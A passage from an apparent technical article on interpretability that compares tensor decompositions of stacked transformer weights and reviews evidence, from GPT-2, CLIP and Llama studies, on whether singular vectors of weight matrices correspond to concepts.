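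For stacked weights, the columns of $U$ span the subspace that the matrices write to, and the columns of $V$ span the subspace that they read from. Each column of $Z$ contains one coefficient for each matrix in the stack. The core entry $G_{pqs}$ is the strength of the interaction between column $p$ of $U$, column $q$ of $V$ and column $s$ of $Z$. CP is the special case in which the core is diagonal, so columns of $U$, $V$ and $Z$ interact only if they have the same index. Tucker needs $R_1 R_2 \cdots R_N$ numbers for the core and $I_1R_1 + \dots + I_NR_N$ for the factor matrices.

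The usual algorithm for computing a Tucker decomposition is the higher-order SVD. For each mode, it unfolds the tensor into a matrix with that mode as the rows and every combination of the other indices as the columns. The left singular vectors of this matrix become the columns of $U$, $V$ or $Z$, and contracting $T$ with all three matrices gives the core. An exact decomposition needs $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ to equal the ranks of the unfolded matrices, which are easy to compute.

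In the example, unfolding along the output mode gives a matrix with rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). The three unfoldings yield these bases:

| Mode | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output (write) | (0.424, 0.906) | (0.906, −0.424) |
| Input (read) | (0.750, 0.662) | (0.662, −0.750) |
| Choice of matrix | (0.526, 0.851) | (0.851, −0.526) |

The first read direction lies between the two mechanisms, 41° from $a_1$ and 12° from $a_2$, and the second is perpendicular to it. The two slices of the core are

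$$G_{::1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.41 & -0.02 \\ 0.01 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{::2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.07 & 0.13 \\ 0.30 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All eight entries are non-zero, and both mechanisms contribute to each of them, so Tucker has not separated the mechanisms. If it had, only the first and last entries would be non-zero. No information is lost, since running Jennrich's algorithm on the core and rotating the result back gives $e_1$, $e_2$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Tucker itself finds the subspaces. If the same two mechanisms were in a pair of 768 × 768 matrices, it would reduce the search to a 2 × 2 × 2 core, which is why *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz--Petrov Generalization* (2026) treats this kind of compression as the usual first step.

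The individual columns of a Tucker factor $U$ are partly arbitrary. Replacing $U$ by $US$, for any invertible matrix $S$, and multiplying the matching mode of the core by $S^{-1}$ leaves the tensor unchanged. Requiring orthonormal columns restricts $S$ to rotations and reflections, and the higher-order SVD selects one of these by ordering the singular values of the unfoldings. The selected columns depend on the relative scale of the matrices in the stack. Halving $W_2$ turns the first read direction by 6°, but it leaves the CP vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ unchanged and alters only their strengths in $W_2$. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that Tucker's vectors and core values are not directly interpretable. This seems right for single columns, but the subspaces they span are well determined and can be interesting in themselves.

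### Properties that come apart beyond matrices

The SVD of a matrix has both orthogonal vectors and a diagonal core. Counting degrees of freedom shows why a tensor decomposition can rarely have both. A set of $n$ orthonormal vectors in $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. The SVD of an $n \times n$ matrix uses two such sets and $n$ singular values, which adds up to $n^2$, the number of entries. An $n \times n \times n$ tensor has $n^3$ entries, but three orthonormal sets and $n$ diagonal values have only $n + 3n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. That is 5 degrees of freedom for 8 entries when $n = 2$, and 145 for 1,000 when $n = 10$. For almost every three-index tensor, we therefore have to choose between a diagonal core, as in CP, and orthogonal vectors, as in Tucker.

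The Eckart–Young theorem doesn't hold for either choice. The squared entries of the stacked example sum to 7. Keeping only the CP term for $M_2$, the larger of the two, leaves a squared error of 2. The rank-one tensor built from the first higher-order SVD direction of each mode leaves 1.18, so the best rank-one approximation blends the mechanisms and isn't one of the CP terms. The best approximation with $R$ terms generally doesn't contain the best one with $R - 1$, so changing $R$ means refitting every term. Truncating the higher-order SVD isn't optimal either, but for a three-index tensor its error is at most $\sqrt{3}$ times the smallest possible error for the chosen core size.

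### When CP has only one answer

Jennrich's algorithm needs as many dimensions as parts in at least two modes. Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s that CP can be unique under weaker conditions. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number $k$ such that every choice of $k$ vectors from the set is linearly independent. Three vectors in a plane, no two of them on the same line, have Kruskal rank 2. If $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$ are the Kruskal ranks of the vectors in the three modes, the decomposition is unique, apart from order and scale, whenever

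$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2 .$$

For a tensor of order $N$, the corresponding condition is that the $N$ Kruskal ranks sum to at least $2R + N - 1$. This always holds when there are two or more terms and their vectors are linearly independent in every mode. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) relies on this corollary. In the stacked example, the three Kruskal ranks are all 2, so their sum is exactly the required 6. If $W_2$ were proportional to $W_1$, the strengths would have Kruskal rank 1 and the condition would fail.

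Terms of equal size do not prevent a CP decomposition from being unique. A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with ones at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) and zeros elsewhere has only one two-term CP decomposition, whereas the SVD of an identity matrix can use any rotated set of axes.

The condition also allows more parts than dimensions, which no SVD can provide. For example, the SVD of the 2 × 5 pentagon matrix has only two terms. If we stacked five versions of this matrix in which the strengths of the five features varied independently, the output directions would have Kruskal rank 2, because no two corners of the pentagon lie on a line through its centre. The input directions and the strengths would each have Kruskal rank 5. The three ranks add up to 12, which equals $2 \times 5 + 2$, so the stack would determine all five mechanisms even though their outputs share two dimensions.

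With vectors in general position and three modes of length $d$, the decomposition is unique for up to $R = 1.5d - 1$ parts, according to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*. Real stacks of weights are less favourable because one mode is usually short. For a 768 × 768 × 12 stack, the three Kruskal ranks sum to at most 1,548, so Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness for at most 773 parts, only five more than the dimension of the residual stream. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decomposition with more parts may still be unique. Later work such as *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) covers some cases that the original theorem does not.

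How much the matrices have in common matters more than these limits. Any stack of twelve OV matrices has an exact CP decomposition with at most 768 terms, made from the 64 SVD terms of each head, with each term given a strength of zero in the other eleven heads. But the 64 terms of one head then have proportional strengths, so the condition for uniqueness fails. If the heads share nothing, stacking them doesn't reduce the ambiguity within each head.

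### What CP costs

Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*, proved that computing a tensor's rank and finding its best rank-one approximation are both NP-hard, even for tensors with three indices. These are worst-case results, but Jennrich's algorithm is fast when its conditions hold. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz--Petrov Generalization* extends the idea to every case covered by Kruskal's theorem by applying a restricted form of Jennrich's contractions to an antisymmetrised version of the tensor.

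A stranger difficulty is that a best approximation with $R$ terms may not exist. Let $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$, write $\circ$ for the outer product, and consider

$$A = x \circ x \circ y + x \circ y \circ x + y \circ x \circ x .$$

This tensor has rank three, although every mode has length two. De Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, approximate it with two terms:

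$$A_n = n\left(x + \tfrac{1}{n}y\right)\circ\left(x + \tfrac{1}{n}y\right)\circ\left(x + \tfrac{1}{n}y\right) \;-\; n\, x \circ x \circ x .$$

Multiplying this out gives $A$ plus a remainder that shrinks as $n$ grows. The error is 0.17 for $n = 10$ and 0.017 for $n = 100$, but it never reaches zero, so every two-term approximation can be improved. As $n$ grows, the norms of the two terms grow without bound. At $n = 100$ each has a norm of about 100, and they cancel almost entirely to leave a tensor of norm 1.7. A researcher who looked only at the fit would find two very large components with nearly identical directions, which would reflect the failed approximation more than the network.

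De Silva and Lim proved that tensors without a best rank-two approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor has some chance of being one. For example, if $W_1$ is the identity matrix and $W_2$ is a rotation by 90°, the product $W_2W_1^{-1}$ is the rotation itself. Its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$, so no two real terms can reproduce the stack of the two matrices. Small changes to either matrix leave the eigenvalues complex. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) shows that a tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition cannot be approximated arbitrarily well with fewer terms than its rank. But the theorem is about exact decompositions, and a fit to trained weights nearly always leaves an error.

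The analyst has to choose $R$. If $R$ is too small, the terms blend mechanisms, as the best rank-one approximation did above. If it is too large, the optimiser can split one mechanism into several terms. For example, it can write the mechanism's read direction as a sum of two vectors, in infinitely many ways, and give each vector its own term with the same write direction and strengths.

The usual fitting method is alternating least squares. It starts from random vectors, holds the factors for all modes but one fixed, solves for the remaining factors, and cycles through the modes until the error stops falling. Each step is an ordinary regression, but the procedure can stall at a poor solution, and different starting points can lead to different parts. Running the fit many times and matching the parts across runs checks for this. If runs with almost the same error yield different parts, the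 data don't determine them, even if the theorem guarantees uniqueness for an exact tensor. Requiring non-negative, orthogonal or sparse factors often stabilises the fit, as Tarasov and colleagues note, but each requirement is also an assumption about the network.

### Tensor trains, trees and their bonds

Tucker's core has one index per mode, so its size grows exponentially with the order. A tensor train replaces the core with a chain of small tensors. For each value of the index $i_n$, the $n$-th tensor supplies a matrix of size $R_{n-1} \times R_n$, and an entry of the full tensor is the product of the selected matrices:

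$$T_{i_1 i_2 \dots i_N} = G^{(1)}_{i_1}\, G^{(2)}_{i_2} \cdots G^{(N)}_{i_N}, \qquad R_0 = R_N = 1 .$$

The storage is the sum of $R_{n-1} I_n R_n$ over all modes, which grows linearly with the order if the $R_n$ stay bounded. The summed indices between neighbouring tensors are called bonds, and bond $n$ carries all the dependence between the first $n$ modes and the rest.

Taylor shows how to build a tensor train with a series of SVDs. The first step reshapes the tensor into a matrix with $i_1$ as its rows and all the other indices as its columns, then takes the SVD. The left singular vectors form the first tensor of the train. The next step multiplies the singular values into the right singular vectors, groups the new bond with $i_2$ as rows, and takes another SVD. Repeating this up to the last mode gives the whole train, and dropping small singular values at each step reduces the bond dimensions.

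A tree tensor network arranges the modes in nested groups. Each mode has a matrix like those in Tucker, and three-index tensors then merge the groups two at a time. For four modes,

$$T_{ijkl} = \sum_{p,q} B_{pq}\,\Big(\sum_{\alpha,\beta} C_{\alpha\beta p}\,U_{i\alpha}V_{j\beta}\Big)\Big(\sum_{\gamma,\delta} D_{\gamma\delta q}\,Y_{k\gamma}Z_{l\delta}\Big).$$

The tensor $C$ combines the first two modes into a group with index $p$, $D$ combines the last two into a group with index $q$, and $B$ joins the two groups. If every bond has length $R$, a binary tree needs $R(I_1 + \dots + I_N) + (N-2)R^3 + R^2$ numbers. Each group's subspace comes from an SVD of the tensor reshaped into a matrix with that group's indices as rows, just as Tucker's subspaces come from SVDs of the unfoldings.

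Bond lengths can show how variables depend on each other. Suppose that four indices take two values each, and that $T_{ijkl}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and $k = l$, and 0 otherwise. In the order $i, j, k, l$, an exact train has bonds of length 2, 1 and 2. The middle bond of length 1 means that the tensor is a product of a function of $(i, j)$ and a function of $(k, l)$. In the order $i, k, j, l$, the middle bond has length 4, because it has to carry the values of both $i$ and $k$ to the cores for $j$ and $l$. CP needs four terms in any order and doesn't directly show that the two pairs are independent. A train or tree therefore makes structure visible only if the researcher orders or groups the modes suitably. Taylor notes that trains work best when modes far apart in the chain have few correlations that nearby modes don't already explain.

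Each mode also needs to be meaningful in itself. An index over heads or layers is, but people who compress models often create extra modes by reshaping a matrix, for example by splitting 768 coordinates into 8 × 8 × 12. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so its coordinates can be rotated without affecting the model, yet the rotation can change every bond length inside such a split.

We can insert $XX^{-1}$ on any bond and absorb the two matrices into the tensors on either side without changing the product. Physicists call this gauge freedom. The two factors of an OV matrix have the same freedom, because the matrix is a small tensor network whose bond has length 64. An individual slice of a tensor in the chain, or a single coordinate of a bond, therefore has no fixed meaning.

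In a network without loops, cutting one bond separates the modes into two groups, so there is an ordinary SVD across the cut, and its singular values don't depend on the gauge. One can also choose every tensor's gauge so that the network becomes an SVD around a selected point. This fixes the bond coordinates, except for signs and tied singular values, but brings back the SVD's limitations, including its orthogonal directions. In the stacked example, splitting off the output mode gives the same blended write directions as the higher-order SVD. This procedure isn't available in a network with loops, because cutting a single bond inside a loop doesn't separate the modes.

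According to Tarasov and colleagues, a tensor train whose entries are all non-negative and suitably normalised is a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of sequences with unobserved states. Its bond can then be read exactly as a hidden state that the network carries from one step to the next. The same constraints turn CP into a model with one unobserved class. Trained weights contain negative numbers and do not satisfy these constraints, so for them a bond index is only a coordinate in a subspace.

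### A unique decomposition can still miss the mechanisms

Kruskal's theorem guarantees only that no other set of $R$ rank-one terms adds up to the same tensor. A tensor can have a unique CP decomposition even if the network is not organised as $R$ rank-one terms. Mathematicians and engineers nevertheless often infer meaning from uniqueness. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) describes a unique CP as a decomposition of the data into interpretable components, and Tarasov and colleagues list "interpretable factors" as a consequence of CP's uniqueness.

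For example, suppose that one matrix copies two coordinates and another copies them at double strength and also swaps them:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $W_2W_1^{-1}$ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Kruskal's condition holds, so the only two-term CP decomposition has one part that reads and writes the sum of the coordinates and one that reads and writes their difference. The description "copy and swap" is just as exact, but CP can't return it as two parts because each operation has rank two. If a ReLU then acts on each coordinate separately, copying and swapping may well be the better description of what the network does, but the stack of two matrices contains no information about the ReLU.

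The block-term decomposition, a sum of small Tucker decompositions, allows parts with more than one dimension. Tarasov and colleagues describe conditions under which the blocks are identifiable, but the basis inside each block can still be changed freely, as in Tucker. The researcher also has to choose the block sizes as well as the number of blocks.

Uniqueness is still valuable because it rules out the objection that a different, equally good CP fit would have led to a different interpretation, and it gives a causal test a definite target. In the stacked example, if $M_2$ is a mechanism, removing its CP term should impair the behaviour attributed to $M_2$ in both matrices and leave the behaviour attributed to $M_1$ intact. An exact fit provides no evidence about whether this would happen.

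The storage figures in this comparison are for a tensor with ten modes of length 100, with every rank or bond dimension set to 10. The full tensor has $10^{20}$ entries.

| | Structure exposed | What the array determines | Cost | When the parts could be the network's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Rank-one parts shared across slices, each with its own strengths | Every part, apart from order and scale, under Kruskal's condition | 10,000 numbers; rank NP-hard to find; iterative fits can stall or diverge | Mechanisms have rank one and recur in different proportions, and $R$ matches their number |
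| Tucker | One subspace per mode, and the interactions between subspaces | The subspaces; single directions only by convention | About $10^{10}$ numbers, nearly all in the core; one SVD per mode | Mechanisms occupy small subspaces; single columns need orthogonal mechanisms as well |
| Tensor train | How strongly the modes before each cut depend on those after it | Singular values and subspaces at each cut, but no bond coordinates without a convention | 82,000 numbers; successive SVDs | The order of the modes follows the order in which the network combines information |
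| Tree tensor network | Dependence between nested groups of modes | The same as for a train, at each branch | 18,100 numbers; SVDs over groups of modes | The network combines its variables in the same groups as the tree |

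## Do singular vectors of weights correspond to concepts?

Researchers who inspect the singular vectors of trained language models often find what look like concepts, although the mathematics of the SVD doesn't guarantee that its directions are meaningful. In the cooking-and-chemistry example, both singular terms were easy to label, but neither was one of the mechanisms. Most of the evidence that singular vectors correspond to concepts comes from one simple way of turning a direction into a list of words.

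### From a direction to a list of tokens

The readout has four steps:

1. Take the SVD of a matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, such as a head's OV matrix or one of the two matrices in an MLP layer.
2. Keep the singular vectors that live in the residual stream. For an OV matrix, these are both the read and the write directions. For an MLP layer, they are the read directions of the first matrix and the write directions of the second, because the vectors on the other side have one entry per neuron.
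3. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary token.
4. List the ten or twenty tokens with the highest scores and look for a theme. Then do the same for the lowest scores, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0.2) for "fire", (0.9, 0.1) for "flame", (−0.8, 0.3) for "ice" and (0.1, 1) for "the". A write direction of (1, 0) gives these tokens scores of 1, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1. The two highest-scoring tokens relate to fire, and "ice" scores lowest.

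For a write direction, the scores are proportional to how much the write would change the model's output if it went straight to the unembedding. This ignores the final normalisation and everything later layers do with the write, so the list is more trustworthy in late layers than in early ones. For a read direction, the list contains the tokens whose vectors point most nearly in that direction. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the same multiplication works for both kinds of direction. But by the middle of the network, the residual stream contains much more than token embeddings, so a read direction may respond to something that no single token's vector resembles.

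### Hand labels and automatic labels in GPT-2

Beren Millidge and Sid Black introduced this use of the SVD in 2022, mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In late layers they found many heads whose singular vectors corresponded to narrower topics within a broad one. One head in layer 22 was about reading and writing. Its second direction corresponded to written things, its third and fourth to recordings, and its seventh to social media. Another head in that layer was mostly about places, but one of its directions corresponded to computer operating systems. A third head had no overall topic, with separate directions for cold, rain, the undead and dogs.

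They labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, taking 40 from the first MLP matrix of each layer. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that mixed several themes. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. They estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 directions were interpretable in the later layers, but most were unreadable at about layer 5 and below. The early layers may still contain concepts, because the unembedding, though a natural way to read the end of the network, may be a bad way to read its beginning.

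The first singular vector was usually an exception. Its list typically contained only the most frequent tokens or the least frequent ones. Brown also reports that the top singular vector was systematically less interpretable in image networks. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair texture, which many image classes share. The direction that a matrix amplifies most may therefore be useful for almost every input, and so not specific to any concept.

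Millidge and Black also used GPT-3 to name the theme of each list, with a second prompt to check the answer, for the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of directions with a theme rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones, which roughly matches the hand labels. But the two methods gave different results for which directions within a matrix were readable, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. In the hand labels, the first direction was poor, the middle ones were best, and later ones declined. In GPT-3's labels, the share with a theme stayed at about 70–80% throughout the first 30. The hand labels seem more credible here, because GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. The overall percentages are still rough, since neither set of labels could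 be compared with a correct answer.

### What deleting a direction tests

They then deleted single directions from a head by replacing its matrix $W$ with $W - \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Deleting a "fire" direction substantially lowered the log-probability of "fire" after a prompt that strongly suggested the word, and deleting other directions had a much smaller effect. Deleting an "ice" direction from the same head raised the log-probability of "fire". A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because many layers contribute to the same prediction.

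This is a causal test, but part of its result follows from how the readout works. If $w_t$ is the unembedding row for token $t$, the deletion changes that token's score directly by an amount proportional to

$$-\,\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,(w_t \cdot u_i).$$

The list ranks tokens by $w_t \cdot u_i$, so deleting the direction changes the scores of the top tokens the most. "Fire" presumably has a negative dot product with the "ice" direction, which would explain why removing that direction raised its probability. The experiment shows that the direction was active on this prompt and that later layers did not cancel the change. But deleting any other direction with "fire" at the top of its list should have a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't show that singular vectors are special.

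### Attention heads in GPT-2 and CLIP

*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) extended the work to both sides of the OV matrix in the smallest GPT-2 model. Molina compared what each singular vector reads with what it writes, for all twelve heads in each of the first, sixth and last layers. Interpretable patterns appeared in no heads in the first layer, one in the sixth, which had terms from politics and chemistry, and nine in the last. In one last-layer head, most of the pairs concerned jobs or industries, such as "Dairy" → "USDA" and "trading" → "Sales". Other heads handled gendered words, place names, people's names or punctuation.

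Molina chose the sign of each pair to bring its write direction as close as possible to some token's embedding. This makes the lists easier to read but also favours readable results. As a check, Molina passed common nouns through the same matrices and found patterns consistent with the singular vectors. The check uses the same weights and vocabulary, so it confirms that the lists describe what the matrices do to those nouns, but it doesn't show which inputs the heads receive in real text.

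In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space. They took the SVD of the OV matrices in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder and projected the write directions into the shared space. They then expressed each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. The phrases are chosen one at a time, favoring those that match the part of the direction the sum still leaves out and those that resemble the phrases already chosen. One direction gave "pink red", "red telephone" and three other phrases about red. Another gave "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos".

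A language model rated each set's coherence on a five-point scale. Without the bonus, the algorithm reconstructed the directions well but chose less coherent sets. Some of the coherence in the final labels therefore comes from the algorithm, so the ratings alone don't show that the directions are coherent. No version reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 phrases. But replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions barely lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, so the phrases kept most of the information needed for those tasks.

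A more demanding test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat. Gentile and colleagues had a language model pick the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, then set the singular values of those directions to zero. They compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen singular values, and with removing whole heads identified by TextSpan, an earlier method based on activations. The worst group is the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately.

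| Edit to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is better evidence than a readable list, because the labels predicted which deletions would help and random deletions did not. However, removing whole heads achieved most of the gain. The random deletions also test only the choice among singular vectors, not whether singular vectors are better units than other directions in the same heads. The effects were smaller elsewhere. Rescaling directions according to their relevance raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage point on three other datasets. After directions linked to nudity or violence were deleted, the share of unsafe queries that retrieved safe content rose by at most 1.5 points.

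### MLP layers and the activation function

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the SVD directly to the two matrices of an MLP layer, despite the activation function between them. It splits the projection matrices into orthogonal rank-one units, each with a "detector" for an input pattern and an "effector" that determines what the unit outputs. A second procedure estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction. The paper reports that on the GPT-2 family the method finds the dominant pathways with several orders of magnitude less computation than methods that train an auxiliary model.

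How exact such an account can be depends on the matrix. The second MLP matrix acts on neuron activations after the nonlinearity, so the outputs of its rank-one terms add up exactly to the layer's output, apart from a constant. The first matrix's terms add up before the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, so whether one term affects the layer's output can depend on which other terms are active. A list of tokens for one of the first matrix's read directions therefore describes part of the neurons' input, but not an independent step in the computation.

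### Scoring directions with automated explanations

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used real text instead of token lists. They took the top three singular vectors on each side of the QK and OV matrices for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and counted the two signs of each vector as separate directions, for a total of 12,288. They ran five million tokens through the model, then gave a language model the 16 passages that most activated each direction and asked it for an explanation. They tested each explanation by using it to distinguish eight activating passages from twenty random ones. They scored the results with F1, which penalizes both wrong choices and missed passages, and on which random guessing scores 0.143.

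Some explanations scored very well. In one head, a query direction responded to words about festivals (0.96) and the matching key direction to months, holidays and seasonal events (1.00). The head made "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween", and setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head related to places, so a single label for the whole head would miss part of what it does.

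Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these directions may have abstract functions that the method cannot describe, but they may also have no single meaning. The researchers also argue that a high score does not show that a direction is meaningful, because automated methods can produce plausible explanations even for random features. The study's ablations are more informative than the scores, but they cover only a few examples.

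The warning about random features comes partly from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. One random version kept the trained embedding and unembedding and randomised everything else. Scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. A network with random weights still preserves some information about which token it received, and a feature that responds to one token is easy to explain.

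The study did find a difference that the scores missed. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less token-specific in later layers. Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features, not singular vectors, but the same problem could affect any direction that researchers judge by how easy it is to explain.

### Why a Gaussian matrix is a weak control

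The unembedding alone could make the token lists readable. Training gives related tokens similar vectors, so a direction that scores "Paris" highly will probably score "London" highly too. Millidge and Black checked for this by applying their readout to random Gaussian matrices, and found no semantic structure in the lists. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the trained unembedding makes any direction readable.

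But a Gaussian matrix differs from a trained one in two ways. It writes to a random subspace of the residual stream, and its singular vectors within that subspace are also random. A trained OV matrix of rank 64 may write to a subspace that mostly encodes place names, in which case nearly any direction in it would give a list of places. The lists would then be readable because of the subspace, not because of the axes found by the SVD.

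A head with a two-dimensional output shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one axis of its output plane promotes sports words, the perpendicular axis promotes music words, and other tokens are negligible. A random direction mixes the two themes. Say a list looks clean if one theme scores at least 1.5 times as high as the other, or if the themes are at opposite ends of the list. Then 87% of random directions look clean, although only two directions are the real axes.

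Random directions do worse when a head writes to more themes. With 64 orthogonal themes, a random direction has 64 components, and the largest two average about 2.3 and 2.0 standard deviations, so its list would usually mix several themes. If singular vectors gave clean lists in such a head, that would be evidence that they are better than arbitrary axes. Finding out which case a trained head falls into requires an experiment.

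The test multiplies the matrix $U$ of a head's 64 write directions by random unit vectors $g$ with 64 entries. Each product $Ug$ is a random direction in the subspace the head writes to. Raters then judge the token lists for these directions and for the singular vectors, without knowing which are which. If the ratings are the same, the topic belongs to the subspace as a whole rather than to individual singular vectors. This outcome is more likely when the singular values are nearly equal, because the individual vectors are then poorly determined.

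In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ran a related control on attention scores instead of token lists. The score between two tokens is a sum of one term per singular value of the QK matrix. They tested Pythia-160M on sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. In the heads involved, one to four terms typically accounted for the extra attention to a token. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, the score was no longer concentrated in a few terms.

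This shows that the sparsity does not come from a few large singular values. The rotated head gives better evidence than a Gaussian matrix because it keeps the original singular values. Rotating within the head's 64-dimensional subspaces changes only the choice of axes, but rotating the whole residual stream also changes which information the head reads.

### When alignment is expected

Franco and colleagues also give a reason to expect singular vectors to match features in some heads. They trained a toy model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its attention head had to respond when one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, whose singular vectors lined up with those two features.

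They proved that in this setting the query-side singular vector $u_1$ is proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$, where $x_1$ is the query feature and $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over all features that occur in query tokens. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity and $u_1$ aligns exactly with $x_1$. Otherwise, $u_1$ tilts away from $x_1$. For example, with only two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $u_1$ is (0.8, −0.6), which is 37° from $x_1$ and perpendicular to $x_2$, so it detects only the first feature. But a token list for $u_1$ would describe the first feature minus some of the second, so the label can be misleading even when the vector is exactly what the head uses.

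In a larger simulation with 20 pairs of features, all the pairs aligned with singular vectors, because training also made the relevant features nearly orthogonal. The pairs had different target strengths, which kept the singular values distinct. When the features were frozen with a spread close to the most uneven measured in GPT-2, their average cosine similarity with the singular vectors was still above 0.75. When a head handled more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors. These results make alignment plausible for attention heads with a few important features, but they concern QK matrices and don't carry over directly to OV or MLP matrices.

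### Neurons, autoencoder features and the case for the SVD

Researchers who have compared singular vectors with neurons tend to find the singular vectors easier to interpret. Millidge and Black found that the token lists of most GPT-2 neurons had no clear theme. Brown describes singular directions in image networks as "at times more interpretable than neurons". These are impressions, not results from blind ratings. The activation function also acts on each neuron separately, which is an advantage of neurons that readability doesn't capture.

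Sparse autoencoders don't have the SVD's limit on the number of directions. Those in Heap and colleagues' main experiments had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream. But autoencoders describe activations, and only approximately, and their features may not match what any particular head reads. Gentile and colleagues compare the requirements of the two methods, noting that the SVD, unlike autoencoders, needs no data or training. A fair comparison of readability would have the same raters judge features from both methods, along with neurons and random directions from the same subspace.

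The SVD method takes little compute and no training data. Each weight matrix needs one SVD and one matrix multiplication, and anyone who repeats the computation gets the same answer, up to signs and ties. The decomposition is exact in that its terms sum to the original matrix, but that exactness doesn't extend to the labels people give the terms. Labelling also takes most of the work. Millidge and Black estimated that a person would need about 330 hours to read 50 directions for every head in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

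Needing no data is a clearer advantage, especially when someone has changed a model and nobody knows which inputs would reveal the change. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, subtracted the old OV matrices from the new ones, and took the SVD of the difference. According to a language model judge, most of the resulting directions matched the subject of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on flowers gave phrases such as "alpine flowers", and fine-tuning on pets gave breeds of dog and cat. The training set fixed the expected theme in advance, which left less room to invent one after reading the directions. Even so, if fine-tuning moved the whole subspace of changes towards flowers, other directions in that subspace would probably look like flowers too.

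## Can singular vectors trace what attention heads pass to one another?

A token list shows which tokens a singular vector would promote if the output layer read it directly. But many heads affect the output mainly through later heads, which read part of what the earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. If singular vectors are good units for describing a head, they should also identify that part.

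Let $B$ be the OV matrix of an earlier head and $x$ the residual stream at the token it attends to. The head adds a multiple of $Bx$ to the stream at its own position. A later head, with matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, can use that vector in three ways:

1. In its query, when it decides where this position should attend. The score for token $j$ changes by $(Bx)^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$.
2. In its key, when another position $i$ decides whether to attend here. The score changes by $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,Bx$.
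3. In its value, when another position copies from here. The copied vector changes by $W_{OV}\,Bx$.

Each case depends on a product $AB$, where $A$ is $W_{QK}^\top$, $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues used the size of this product to measure how strongly two heads are connected, and called the result the composition score:

$$\mathrm{CS}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}.$$

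The score is zero if $A$ ignores everything that $B$ writes. Writing both matrices as SVDs shows what else affects it. If $A$ has singular values $\alpha_i$ and read directions $r_i$, and $B$ has singular values $\beta_j$ and write directions $w_j$, then

$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i^2\,\beta_j^2\,(r_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2\,\sum_j \beta_j^2}.$$

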